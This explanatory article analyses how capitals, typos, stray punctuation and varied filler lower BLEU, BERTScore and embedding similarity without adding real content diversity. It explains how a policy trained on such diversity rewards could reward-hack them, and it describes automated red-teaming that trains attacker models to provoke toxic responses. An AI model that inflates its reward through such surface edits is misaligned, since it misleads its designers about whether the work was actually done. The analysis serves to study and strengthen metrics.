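# Reward hacking of similarity-based diversity metrics: how surface edits raise BLEU, BERTScore and embedding-distance scores without real variety

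## What do similarity-based diversity metrics measure?

A diversity metric is a number that represents how varied a set of texts is. Researchers report these metrics to show that a language model does not keep repeating a few outputs, and some also use them in training to reward the model for varied outputs. Measures of quality cannot replace them. *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (Nguyen, 2021) gives the example of a story whose heroine takes a yacht to school. This is more creative than having her take the bus, but a score based on word probability would be lower because "yacht" is the less probable word. Most common diversity metrics are based on similarity. A program compares the texts with one another, and the less alike they are, the higher the diversity score.

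Texts can differ in wording or in substance, however. Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, had crowdworkers write sets of answers to a single question. For the question "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?" two of the sets read:

| Set A | Set B |
|---|---|
| Pretty much everything. | Not much. |
| Nothing, really. | It was pretty dull. |
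| You won't believe what happened! | Blah, you didn't miss anything. |
| Why do you even care? | Not anything that important. |
| What were you doing that was more important than this? | Very little, it was uneventful. |

The answers in set B all amount to "nothing much", while those in set A range from everything to nothing. Tevet and Berant encouraged all the workers to vary their words and phrases, but asked for varied content in only some of the sets. So both sets have form diversity, which is variety in wording, syntax or style, but only set A has content diversity, which is variety in what the texts say. Someone who asks a model for five ideas presumably wants content diversity. People were much better at spotting it than any automatic metric Tevet and Berant tried, and the way the metrics work partly explains why.

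### Counting shared words

BLEU dates from 2002, when Kishore Papineni and colleagues published it as a score for machine translation: the closer a candidate translation comes to a human reference, the higher its BLEU. The unit of comparison is the n-gram, a run of *n* consecutive words. For each length *n*, one counts the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference and divides by the number of n-grams in the candidate:

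$$p_n = \frac{\sum_{g} \min\big(C(g),\, R(g)\big)}{\sum_{g} C(g)}$$

where $C(g)$ and $R(g)$ are the number of times the n-gram $g$ occurs in the candidate and in the reference. The minimum in the numerator is the "clipping", and it stops a candidate from scoring by repetition. Against the reference "pretty much everything", the candidate "much much much" would otherwise have a perfect precision for single words, since each of its words occurs in the reference. With clipping, the one "much" in the reference can match only once, and the precision drops to 1/3.

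BLEU then takes the geometric mean of these precisions, usually for *n* from 1 to 4, and multiplies it by a brevity penalty (BP). Without the penalty a candidate could do well by offering two or three safe words and stopping there. With $c$ for the length of the candidate and $r$ for that of the reference:

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot \Big(\prod_{n=1}^{N} p_n\Big)^{1/N}, \qquad \text{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

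If "It was pretty dull" from set B is the candidate and "Very little, it was uneventful" is the reference, two of the candidate's four words match, ignoring case and punctuation, and so does one of its three word pairs. The geometric mean for *n* up to 2 is therefore about 0.41. The candidate is one word shorter than the reference, so the brevity penalty is about 0.78 and the BLEU about 0.32. With *n* up to 4 the score would be zero, because the texts share no run of three words and a geometric mean is zero if any of its terms is zero. In its original use, BLEU largely avoids this by pooling counts over a whole corpus, and *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) also mentions a smoothed variant for single sentences. Either way, the two answers already score as rather dissimilar, though both mean that nothing much happened.

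BLEU needs a reference, and a set of model outputs does not come with one. Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Texygen*, let the outputs serve as references for each other. Their worry was mode collapse, in which a generator ends up producing one sentence or a small family of near-copies. Ordinary BLEU cannot detect this: as *Generative Adversarial Networks for text using word2vec intermediaries* (2019) points out, a generator that repeats a single sentence from the corpus for ever gets a score of 100%. Self-BLEU takes each text in turn as the candidate, uses all the others as its references, and averages the results. Zhu and colleagues gave the definition in words; *Story Generation from Visual Inputs* (2024) writes it as

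$$\text{Self-BLEU}(S) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{BLEU}\big(s_i,\; S \setminus \{s_i\}\big)$$

for a set $S$ of $N$ texts. A high value means that the texts share many n-grams, so a lower Self-BLEU counts as more diverse.

A Self-BLEU score is hard to interpret without the n-gram length and the number of texts compared, because it depends heavily on both. Among the six text generators that Zhu and colleagues compared, Self-BLEU ranged only from 0.916 to 0.966 with n-grams of up to two words, but from 0.408 to 0.780 with n-grams of up to five. Each extra text is another reference that might contain a match, so a larger set tends to look less diverse. *Generative Adversarial Networks for text using word2vec intermediaries* notes that Zhu and colleagues do not make clear how many sentences they used, and uses 1,000, comparing each with the other 999.

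Distinct-n does without comparisons between texts. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, used it on chatbots that answered almost anything with "I don't know". One pools all the outputs and computes

$$\text{Distinct-}n = \frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-grams}}{\text{total number of words}}$$

so that higher means more diverse. Tevet and Berant divide by the total number of n-grams instead, which gives somewhat higher values for *n* above 1. For single words the two versions agree, and the sets above are short enough to check by hand. Counting contractions as one word, set A has 22 different words out of 25, or 0.88, and set B has 16 out of 20, or 0.80. Set B gives the same message five times and still scores nearly as well, because it hardly ever uses a word twice.

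Li and colleagues saw this gap between lexical and semantic diversity in their own work. Their method raised distinct-2 on Twitter conversations from 0.107 to 0.270. When they added an existing technique for making outputs differ from each other, lexical diversity rose further but semantic diversity did not. They give the example of "I don't know" and "I haven't a clue", which differ in wording but mean the same thing.

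### Comparing vectors

Paraphrases share few words, and this is the weakness that BERTScore tries to repair. Zhang and colleagues give the reference "people like foreign cars", for which BLEU prefers "people like visiting places abroad" to "consumers prefer imported cars". BERTScore still matches pieces of one text to pieces of the other, but it replaces exact matches with degrees of likeness. A pre-trained language model such as BERT turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words as well as on the token itself. The likeness of two tokens is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way. Each token takes as its partner the most similar token in the other text, even if some other token has already taken that partner; this is "greedy" matching. Let the reference have the token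 vectors $u_1, \dots, u_m$ and the candidate the token vectors $v_1, \dots, v_l$, all of length 1, so that the cosine of two vectors is simply their product $u_i \cdot v_j$. Then:

$$R = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_{j}\, (u_i \cdot v_j), \qquad P = \frac{1}{l} \sum_{j=1}^{l} \max_{i}\, (u_i \cdot v_j), \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Recall, $R$, is high when every token in the reference has a close match in the candidate, and precision, $P$, is high when every token in the candidate has a close match in the reference. In a set of model outputs, neither text in a pair is the reference, so $F_1$ is convenient because it doesn't depend on their order.

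Zhang and colleagues also offer an optional weighting, which counts rare words more than common ones, and a rescaling, which spreads out raw scores that fall in a narrow range. For each language and model, they paired random sentences from a web crawl to make a million pairs, took the average score $b$ of these unrelated pairs as a floor, and mapped every score $R$ to $(R - b)/(1 - b)$. Rescaling doesn't change any rankings, but it does change how much the score counts when it is combined with other terms in a reward. If $b$ were 0.8, the same difference between two texts would count five times as much relative to those terms after rescaling.

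BERTScore agreed with human judges better than earlier metrics did on the outputs of 363 translation and captioning systems. Those judges rated the quality of each candidate against its reference, so the results do not show whether an average of many BERTScores tracks variety.

An encoder can also give a whole text a single vector, its embedding. Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, adapted BERT so that the cosine similarity of two embeddings reflects closeness in meaning. With $\phi$ for the encoder:

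$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{\phi(a) \cdot \phi(b)}{\|\phi(a)\| \, \|\phi(b)\|}, \qquad \text{embedding distance} = 1 - \cos(a, b)$$

Dividing by the lengths of the vectors leaves only their directions, so the distance is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for vectors at right angles. Sentence-BERT's advance was mainly in speed. To find the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences, BERT has to process about 50 million pairs, which takes about 65 hours. Sentence-BERT processes each sentence once, and the search takes about 5 seconds. This speed matters a lot in training, because a diversity reward may have to compare every new text with thousands of others.

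### From a pair of texts to a reward

BERTScore and cosine similarity apply to two texts at a time. Tevet and Berant turn any symmetric similarity $m_{\text{sim}}$ into a score for a set by averaging over all pairs and reversing the sign:

$$m_{\text{div}}(S) = -\frac{1}{\binom{|S|}{2}} \sum_{i > j} m_{\text{sim}}(s_i, s_j)$$

Five answers make ten pairs, and the diversity of the set is minus the mean of the ten similarities. With cosine similarity, adding 1 to the result gives the mean embedding distance. Tevet and Berant mention alternatives to averaging over pairs, including one that clusters the embeddings and measures how widely they scatter around the cluster centres, and one that measures the volume the embeddings span.

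Reinforcement learning can use a diversity score as a reward. The policy, which is the model in training, produces a text, a reward function assigns it a number, and an update makes the policy more likely to produce texts with high rewards. The reward is the policy's only information about what its designers want. A score for a whole set of texts has to be adapted, since each text needs its own reward. Designers can reward each new text for being dissimilar to a store of earlier ones, or they can sample several texts for the same prompt and reward each for what it adds to the group's diversity.

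Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing what the designers of the reward wanted to encourage. Diversity rewards are open to it because the designers usually want content diversity, but the reward rises whenever measured similarity falls. Similarity can fall because of a new idea, a surface edit (a change that leaves the content the same, such as a switch to capitals) or filler (text before or after the content that contributes nothing to the task).

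### Curiosity-driven red teaming

*Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld et al., 2024) uses a reward of this kind that later work has copied. Red teaming is the search for inputs that make a model misbehave, ideally before its release. Hong and colleagues automated the search with a small policy, a 137-million-parameter GPT-2, that writes test prompts for a target model. A classifier reads the target's response $y$ and returns a probability $R(y)$ that the response is toxic. A policy trained on this reward alone soon finds a few prompts that work and keeps producing them. Hong and colleagues therefore also rewarded novelty, an idea known as curiosity in research on exploration in reinforcement learning, so that the reward for a prompt falls each time the policy repeats it.

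The full objective, with the novelty terms written out, is

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\Big[ R(y) - \beta D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \lambda_E \log \pi(x|z) + \lambda_B B_{\text{SelfBLEU}}(x) + \lambda_C B_{\text{Cos}}(x) \Big]$$

Here $z$ is the text that the policy $\pi$ receives and $x$ is the prompt it writes. The term with $D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalizes the policy for moving away from the original GPT-2, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which keeps its prompts close to natural language. The entropy bonus, $-\lambda_E \log \pi(x|z)$, is larger for prompts to which the policy gave a low probability, which keeps its choices random. For instruction-following tasks, Hong and colleagues added a penalty equal to another classifier's estimate of the probability that the prompt is gibberish.

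The novelty terms compare the new prompt with $\mathcal{X}$, the store of all the prompts that the policy has written in training so far:

$$B_{\text{SelfBLEU}}(x) = -\sum_{n=1}^{K} \text{SelfBLEU}_{\mathcal{X}}(x, n), \qquad B_{\text{Cos}}(x) = -\sum_{p \in \mathcal{X}} \cos(x, p)$$

In these formulas, SelfBLEU is the BLEU of one prompt against the store, and $K$ is the number of n-gram lengths. The cosine is the standard one defined above for embeddings. The paper prints squared norms in the denominator, which would divide every cosine by the lengths of the two vectors a second time, so the similarity of two texts would depend on vector length as well as direction. The two versions are equal for vectors of length 1. The sum over the store is also puzzling because it has no fixed limit as the store grows, yet the appendix describes both novelty rewards as bounded between 0 and 1, like the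 toxicity reward. An average would fit that description better.

Hong and colleagues intended Self-BLEU to measure form and added the cosine term because Self-BLEU does not measure semantics. Both terms have a weight of 1.0, compared with 0.01 for the entropy bonus and 0.001 for the divergence penalty, so novelty counts for about as much as toxicity. The gibberish penalty discourages nonsense. Only the embeddings check whether a new prompt raises a new subject, and they do so indirectly.

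By the paper's own measures, the policy's prompts were more diverse than those from earlier reinforcement learning methods, in both Self-BLEU and embedding distance, and they drew toxic responses at least as often. Separate runs for each term showed that the entropy bonus alone did not improve Self-BLEU diversity, while the Self-BLEU reward also improved embedding diversity. It is less clear how much of the added diversity was in content, because the evaluation metrics were closely related to the quantities the policy was trained to increase. Hong and colleagues drew 100 samples of 100 prompts at each toxicity threshold and computed one minus Self-BLEU and one minus cosine similarity. A policy that had only learned to make its prompts look different would have produced a similar rise. They warn that novelty rewards can dominate the objective unless their weights are tuned, and the right weights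 may depend on the model and the task.

### The same rewards in 2026

*TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains three models in turn: an attacker that writes prompts, a defender that responds to them, and an evaluator that judges the responses. The attacker's reward reuses the Self-BLEU and cosine terms of Hong and colleagues, including the squared norms, and compares each new successful prompt with a pool of earlier ones. The function $e^{ks} - 1$, with $k = \ln(11/6)$, is meant to turn a similarity $s$ into a penalty that grows faster as similarity rises and reaches 5/6 at $s = 1$.

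However, the signs in the printed equations contradict the text, which describes a greater penalty for greater similarity. Both similarities enter the function with a minus sign, and the total reward then subtracts the result, so under the literal formula an attacker would get a higher reward for repeating itself. The mistake is most likely in the write-up rather than in the training.

The attacker also earns a reward from a language-model judge for keeping the core meaning of the basic request it starts from. Tan and colleagues therefore intend the attacks built from any one request to vary a good deal in form but not in content.

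Diversity rewards have a place outside red teaming too. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Patch the Distribution Mismatch*, train a policy to rewrite worked solutions to mathematics problems, so that another model can learn from the rewrites while losing less of its general ability. The policy samples a group of rewrites for each problem. A quality gate, which is a rule that pays the diversity reward only to texts that pass a quality or correctness test, excludes those with a wrong answer or faulty reasoning. For the set $S$ of rewrites that remain, Wang and colleagues halve the embedding distance so that it lies between 0 and 1, and take the mean over all pairs as the diversity $D(S)$. Each rewrite $k$ then earns its marginal contribution, or nothing if that is negative:

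$$r_k = \max\big(0,\; D(S) - D(S \setminus \{k\})\big)$$

Suppose that three rewrites pass the gate. Two are near-copies at a distance of 0.1, and the third is at a distance of 0.3 from both. The mean pairwise distance is about 0.23. Without the third rewrite, the mean would be 0.1, so the third earns about 0.13. Without either near-copy, the mean would rise to 0.3, so the near-copies earn nothing. The calculation is the same whether the third rewrite reached the answer by a different route or took the same route in a different tone.

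## How do small edits lower measured similarity?

The effect of an edit depends on what a metric compares: strings of characters, token vectors or embeddings of whole texts. A sentence short enough for calculation by hand makes the differences visible. Suppose that a model has produced this sentence twice:

*the committee will publish its report next week*

Two identical copies of a text contain only one idea, and they have a BLEU and BERTScore of 1 and an embedding distance of 0. The calculations below use edits to one or both copies that don't change the news about the committee.

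### Capitals and commas

BLEU compares words as strings of characters, so unless the program lower-cases its input, "publish" is as different from "PUBLISH" as it is from "banana". If one of two identical eight-word texts is put in capitals, no words match and BLEU falls from 1 to 0 (or to a small positive number in a smoothed version). Lower-casing both texts returns the score to 1.

Much smaller edits also work, because each word belongs to several n-grams. Capitalizing only "publish" costs one of the eight single words, but two of the seven word pairs, three of the six runs of three and four of the five runs of four. With the edited copy as the candidate and the untouched copy as the reference, the precisions are:

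| Edit to one copy | *n* = 1 | *n* = 2 | *n* = 3 | *n* = 4 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8/8 | 7/7 | 6/6 | 5/5 | 1.00 |
| "next week" moved to the front | 8/8 | 6/7 | 4/6 | 3/5 | 0.77 |
| Stray comma after "publish" | 8/9 | 6/8 | 4/7 | 2/6 | 0.60 |
| "PUBLISH" in capitals | 7/8 | 5/7 | 3/6 | 1/5 | 0.50 |
| Eight unrelated words in front | 8/16 | 7/15 | 6/14 | 5/13 | 0.44 |
| Every word in capitals | 0/8 | 0/7 | 0/6 | 0/5 | 0.00 |

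Capitalizing one word in the middle of the sentence halves the score, since the fourth root of 7/8 × 5/7 × 3/6 × 1/5 is exactly 0.5. The comma row assumes a program that splits punctuation into separate tokens. A program that splits only at spaces would treat "publish," as a new word, and the comma would then lower the score as much as the capitals do.

Distinct-n is just as easy to raise. The two copies together have 8 different words out of 16, so distinct-1 is 0.50. If one copy is in capitals, all 16 words count as different and the score rises to 1, the maximum.

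### Filler and word counts

For the row with eight unrelated words, put "thanks for asking, here is one more idea" in front of one copy. All the original n-grams survive, but they are now a smaller share of a longer text. The candidate has 16 words, 15 pairs, 14 runs of three and 13 runs of four, and the numbers of matches are still 8, 7, 6 and 5:

$$\text{BLEU} = \left(\tfrac{8}{16} \cdot \tfrac{7}{15} \cdot \tfrac{6}{14} \cdot \tfrac{5}{13}\right)^{1/4} \approx 0.44$$

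The brevity penalty does not apply here because the candidate is longer than the reference. With the roles reversed, every n-gram in the short copy has a match in the long one, so all four precisions are 1. But the candidate is now half as long as its reference, so the brevity penalty is $e^{1 - 16/8} = e^{-1}$ and BLEU is about 0.37. Self-BLEU averages the two directions, which gives about 0.41 for this pair.

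If the second copy gets filler of its own, such as "good morning everyone, I hope you are well", the two texts have equal lengths and BLEU is 0.44 in both directions. More filler makes the matches a smaller share of each text, so with 24 unrelated words in front of each copy, BLEU would be about 0.21.

Adding filler to copies lowers their BLEU only if the filler differs between them. If both copies get the same greeting, its words match too, and all the precisions return to 1. Shared filler can even make different texts score as similar, so a model that opens every answer with the same greeting lowers its own diversity score. For example, two eight-word sentences with no word in common have a BLEU of 0. With the same eight-word greeting in front of each, they have 8 matching words out of 16, 7 matching pairs out of 15 and so on, which gives a BLEU of 0.44 again.

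How much the filler has to vary depends on how the metric combines comparisons. Suppose a model rotates ten greetings through a hundred outputs, so each greeting occurs in ten of them. Self-BLEU counts a match with any of the other 99 texts, so every greeting is matched and the rotation barely lowers the score. The rotation lowers an average of BLEU over separate pairs more, because each text shares its greeting with only 9 of the 99 others.

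### Filler and vectors

BERTScore softens the effect of filler but does not remove it. Take each word to be one token, and suppose that the eight content tokens match their copies at 1.0, while each filler token finds a partner at 0.6. If both texts carry eight words of different filler:

$$P = R = \frac{8 \times 1.0 + 8 \times 0.6}{16} = 0.8$$

so $F_1$ is 0.8 as well. If only one text has filler, every token in the other still has a perfect partner. One of precision and recall stays at 1, and $F_1$ is about 0.89.

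BERTScore falls less than BLEU because it uses greedy matching, which pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text. In this example, even a poor match adds 0.6 to the sum, whereas it would add nothing to BLEU. With 24 words of filler in each text, the score would be 0.70, and more filler could never push it below 0.6. Rescaling makes the drop larger. If unrelated texts also average 0.6 in the model used, a raw score of 0.8 becomes (0.8 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6), or 0.5.

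For embeddings, let $s$ be the direction of the shared content, and let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be the directions of the two pieces of filler. All three have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Filler enters with a weight $w$, so the two texts have the embeddings $s + w f_1$ and $s + w f_2$. Only the shared part contributes to their product, which is 1, while each vector has the squared length $1 + w^2$:

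$$\cos = \frac{1}{1 + w^2}$$

At $w = 0.5$ the cosine is 0.8, and at $w = 1$ it is 0.5, so the embedding distance between two statements of the same fact rises from 0 to 0.2 or 0.5. If only one text has filler, the cosine is $1/\sqrt{1 + w^2}$, or about 0.89 and 0.71 for the same values of $w$. If $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the same, the cosine returns to 1.

Both calculations are illustrations that ignore context. In a real model, "committee" after a greeting scores below 1.0 against "committee" at the start of a text, and an encoder doesn't simply add filler to content.

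Adding up sentence embeddings is still a fair approximation of a document's embedding. In *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024) used regression to reconstruct document embeddings as weighted sums of their sentence embeddings. Across eight models and five datasets, the sums accounted for 88% of the variance on average and at least 75% in every case. These figures somewhat overstate the accuracy of the approximation, because the regression chose the best weights.

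The reason is pooling, the step in which an encoder combines many token vectors into one, often by averaging them. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, treat a text's embedding as an average of $k$ sentence vectors of length 1. They prove that the mean cosine distance between the text and its own sentences is

$$C_{\text{mean}} = 1 - \sqrt{1 - \tfrac{k-1}{k}\, C_{\text{pair}}}$$

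where $C_{\text{pair}}$ is the mean cosine distance between the sentences. The more varied the sentences, the less the whole resembles any one of them. For two sentences at right angles the formula gives a distance of 0.29, which is the cosine of 0.71 from the toy model with equal weights. Gao and colleagues then checked the relation on a real encoder, bge-large, by joining sentences from scientific papers in groups of ten and encoding each group as one text. The two distances had a rank correlation of 0.88, so the relation survives in practice, though not as an exact law.

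### Why the same filler can raise similarity

The toy model's least realistic assumption is that filler and content are at right angles. In many encoders, all texts point in roughly the same direction, a property known as anisotropy, so even unrelated texts have a high cosine. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) measured the average cosine between random pairs of Reddit comments. It was 0.111 for mpnet and 0.520 for BGE, both encoders trained for sentence similarity, and 0.924 for DeBERTa, a general-purpose language model without that training.

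To include this in the toy model, let any two unrelated pieces of text have a cosine of $c$ instead of 0. The cosine of two copies with different filler becomes

$$\cos = \frac{1 + 2wc + w^2 c}{1 + 2wc + w^2}$$

and the same algebra gives $c(1+w)^2/(1 + 2wc + w^2)$ for two texts that differ in content as well as filler. With $w = 1$ and Liu and Shu's averages for $c$:

| Encoder | Copies, no filler | Copies, different filler | Unrelated texts, no filler | Unrelated texts, different filler |
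|---|---|---|---|---|
| mpnet | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| BGE | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| DeBERTa | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

These values are calculated, not measured, but they help explain findings that seem to conflict. Filler lowers the measured similarity between near-copies and raises it between unrelated texts. It therefore raises the diversity score of a model that keeps producing near-copies, and would lower the score of a model whose outputs already differ. With an encoder like DeBERTa, filler can't change either score much.

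*Pooling and Semantic Shift* includes a second theorem on how averaging brings vectors closer together. If each vector in a set is averaged with others drawn at random from the same set, the mean pairwise distance always shrinks. With unnormalized dot products, the guaranteed shrinkage is at most $1/n$ of the original distance for $n$ texts. Cosine distance shrinks more, because averages of unlike vectors are short, and dividing by their length magnifies whatever they have in common.

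### Case and typos in real models

Whether capitals affect a neural metric depends first on its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. An uncased tokenizer converts all text to lower case, so the model receives identical input for "publish" and "PUBLISH" and the similarity of the copies is exactly 1. A cased tokenizer keeps the capitals. It may have a single token for "publish" but none for "PUBLISH", so it splits the capitalized word into pieces such as "PUB", "L" and "ISH".

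The splitting matters for BERTScore because each piece counts as a token in the average. If one of the eight words breaks into three pieces that match at 0.6, precision is (7 + 1.8)/10 = 0.88, recall is (7 + 0.6)/8 = 0.95, and $F_1$ is about 0.91. If all eight words break up this way, $F_1$ is 0.6. A stray comma adds only one poorly matched token, so $F_1$ would be about 0.98. The 0.6 match is invented, as in the earlier calculation, but the example shows that the same edit can lower the score a lot or not at all, depending on the model used to compute it. Tevet and Berant ran BERTScore with RoBERTa-large, which has a cased tokenizer, whereas capitals would not affect the score with bert-base-uncased, another common choice.

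Magomere, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), in *When Claims Evolve*, ran a large test of sentence encoders on edits of this kind. Their encoders had to find the right fact-check for a claim in a tweet, first for the original claim and then for a version with capitals, typos or other changes. They scored the results by mean average precision (MAP), which is higher the nearer the right fact-check comes to the top of the list. The changes in MAP on one of their datasets, in percentage points, included:

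| Encoder | Tokenizer | All capitals | Heavy typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-distilroberta-v1 | Cased | −35.4 | −13.9 |
| sentence-t5-base | Cased | −15.8 | −7.1 |
| all-MiniLM-L12-v2 | Uncased | 0.0 | −13.6 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | Uncased | 0.0 | −8.4 |
| NV-Embed-v2 | Cased | −0.6 | 0.0 |

An uncased tokenizer eliminates the effect of capitalization, but typos still break words into unfamiliar pieces. NV-Embed-v2 is robust even though its tokenizer is cased. It derives from Mistral-7B, a much larger language model, and Magomere and colleagues suggest that its size and more varied training text are the reason.

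MAP is an indirect guide to diversity scores because it depends on the order of the candidates, and could stay the same even if every cosine similarity fell. Also, only the claims were capitalized, while the fact-checks kept their ordinary spelling. A diversity metric compares outputs with one another. If all of them are in capitals, they may well end up close together again, as texts with shared filler do, so the gain in measured diversity comes from mixing styles.

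Other experiments point to tokenization as the cause. *Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers* (2025) compares a standard tokenizer-based language model with one that builds words up from bytes. Putting the questions in several benchmarks in capitals lowered the tokenizer-based model's accuracy three times as much as the byte-based model's. Vu (2022), in *Layer or Representation Space*, found that BERT-based metrics were most robust when they used character-level vectors, rather than token-level ones, from the model's first layer.

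*How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) compares language models' internal representations of a text before and after an edit. Character substitutions and typos reduced similarity the most, while shuffling left it comparatively high. According to the paper, part of the drop may be an artefact, because a typo changes the number of tokens and the positions in the two texts no longer line up.

Uncased tokenizers, which protect a metric from changes in capitalization, are also becoming rarer. Lionis, Ju and colleagues (2026) point out in *To Case or Not to Case* that the most recent state-of-the-art language models come only in cased versions. A research group that replaces an old uncased encoder with a newer one may therefore make its metric sensitive to capitalization without noticing, unless it lower-cases the texts itself.

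### Where the filler goes

Lee and colleagues also inserted irrelevant text into documents and measured the cosine between the embeddings before and after. The irrelevant text was Lorem Ipsum, the mock Latin that printers use as a placeholder. Position turned out to matter a great deal, and so did the technique by which the encoder represents word order:

| Position encoding | Inserted at the start | Inserted at the end |
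|---|---|---|
| Absolute (a fixed vector for each position) | 0.885 | 0.963 |
| Rotary (a rotation that depends on the position) | 0.819 | 0.968 |
| ALiBi (a bias that depends on the distance between tokens) | 0.981 | 0.999 |

The insertions were 20% as long as the document, according to the paper's discussion of these results, but its list of conditions has nothing between 10% and 25%. Larger insertions had larger effects. In shuffled documents, whichever sentence came first still had the greatest weight, so writers' habit of putting important things first doesn't explain the effect.

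In this experiment only one of the two texts had filler. In the toy model with right angles, filler in both texts squares the cosine, which would turn 0.885 into 0.78 for filler at the start and 0.963 into 0.93 for filler at the end. A varied greeting would therefore lower the cosine about three times as much as a varied sign-off. But mock Latin is an extreme kind of filler, and polite English might move the embeddings less. The near-immunity of the ALiBi models may also be partly due to anisotropy, since one of the two was a plain pre-trained language model whose cosines are probably high for any pair of texts.

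OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, a newer commercial encoder, also weights the beginning of a text more heavily than the rest. *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) reports the cosine similarity between its embeddings of whole texts and of their parts. On one dataset, the similarity was 0.87 for the beginning, 0.75 for the middle and 0.73 for the end.

Lee and colleagues suspect that truncation during training causes the bias. Encoders have a maximum input length, and programs usually cut longer texts off at the end, so the later positions get less training. Truncation also matters when the encoder is in use. Liu and Shu, for example, encoded at most 256 tokens of each comment with DeBERTa. With that limit, 200 tokens of filler at the start would leave room for only 56 tokens of content, and with 256 the metric would compare only filler. Filler beyond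 the limit has no effect.

Embedding similarity also changes less consistently with the amount of filler than word overlap does. Goel, Lee and Ramchandran (2025), in *SAGE*, inserted irrelevant passages into long documents or removed parts of them, and scored each metric on how closely its similarity fell in proportion to the change. Jaccard similarity, the share of words that two texts have in common, scored 0.905, while five commercial encoders scored between 0.725 and 0.794. This makes the effect of an extra sentence of filler harder for an exploiter to predict, though a policy in training can learn it by trial and error.

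### Length by itself

Text length can change a similarity score even without irrelevant additions. Liu and Shu cut 20,000 Reddit comments to their first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words and measured the average cosine similarity between comments at each length. From 10 words to 150, the average rose from 0.904 to 0.968 with DeBERTa and from 0.452 to 0.612 with BGE, but stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 with mpnet. For BGE, shortening the comments from 150 words to 10 raised the mean embedding distance by about 40%, from 0.388 to 0.548, even though the same people were writing about the same subjects.

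Liu's earlier study had reported that conservative discussion on Reddit became more uniform after late 2022. Comments had been getting shorter until 2022 and then stopped shrinking, and this appeared in the measure as a break in the trend. When Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, 81% of the effect remained.

*Length is a Curse and a Blessing for Document-level Semantics* (2023) gives a more extreme example, in which artificially lengthening the questions "what is NLP?" and "what is computer vision?" raised their cosine similarity from 0.06 to 0.42. *Sticking to the Mean* (2025) describes "sticky" tokens, which, when inserted repeatedly, pull the similarity of two sentences towards the model's average token similarity. In one model that average was around 0.8, so sticky filler would lower the similarity of copies towards 0.8 and raise the similarity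 of unrelated sentences towards it, much as in the extended toy model.

Gao and colleagues dispute that length is the underlying cause. They argue that a long text on a single subject keeps a distinctive embedding, and that embeddings become more similar when they pool sentences on different subjects. Liu and Shu's experiment can't separate the two explanations, because a longer excerpt of a comment usually covers more subjects too. Filler unrelated to the content counts as a change of subject under either explanation.

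Token-based metrics differ in how they respond to text length. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) compares nine sources of news text, from full articles of about 450 words to summaries of about 50. Scores related to distinct-n correlated strongly with length, and longer texts looked less diverse because common words recur. Self-BLEU correlated only weakly with length. The average BERTScore between texts varied little, from 0.667 to 0.702 across the nine sources. A shift of a few hundredths, which one form of filler might cause, would therefore be as large as the whole difference between human and machine writers in that comparison.

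Taken together, the calculations and tests give the following picture of which edits raise measured diversity when the content stays the same:

| Edit | BLEU and Self-BLEU | BERTScore | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals in some texts | Strong effect, unless the program lower-cases | None with an uncased tokenizer; otherwise depends on the model | None with an uncased tokenizer; strong in some cased encoders, slight in large ones |
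| Typos | Strong effect | Some effect, through broken-up words | Depends on the encoder; least in large ones |
| Stray punctuation | Strong effect in short texts | Probably slight | Probably slight |
| Different filler in each text | Strong effect, and grows with the amount | Moderate effect, with a floor | Moderate effect on near-copies, greatest at the start |
| The same filler in every text | Backfires | Backfires | Backfires |
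| Shorter texts | Little effect | Little effect | Strong in some encoders, none in others |

The entries for punctuation rest on the calculations alone, since Magomere and colleagues did not test it separately.

### Changes of meaning that hardly register

The opposite error, scoring texts as similar when their content differs, is also common. It doesn't help an exploiter, but it distorts diversity scores just as much. For example, "the committee will not publish its report next week" contradicts "the committee will publish its report next week", but the pair has a BLEU of 0.60. This is the same score as for the stray comma, because "not" also adds one token in the middle of the sentence. The all-capitals copy, which says nothing new, has a BLEU of 0 and so counts as far more diverse.

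BERTScore is particularly poor at distinguishing numbers. In *FinNuE*, Huang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found a score of 0.97 between a report of a 2% revenue increase and a report of a 20% increase. They also compared "Revenue increased by 4%" with versions that changed the figure to 3.56% or 40%. The 40% version scored higher, at 0.976 against 0.964. Part of the reason is that the tokenizer splits 3.56 into three tokens, so the sentence with the closer number has more tokens without a good match. Huang and colleagues also blame the digit shared by 4 and 40, but this is less convincing because the tokenizer treats each of those numbers as a single token. The identical words around them are a more likely explanation.

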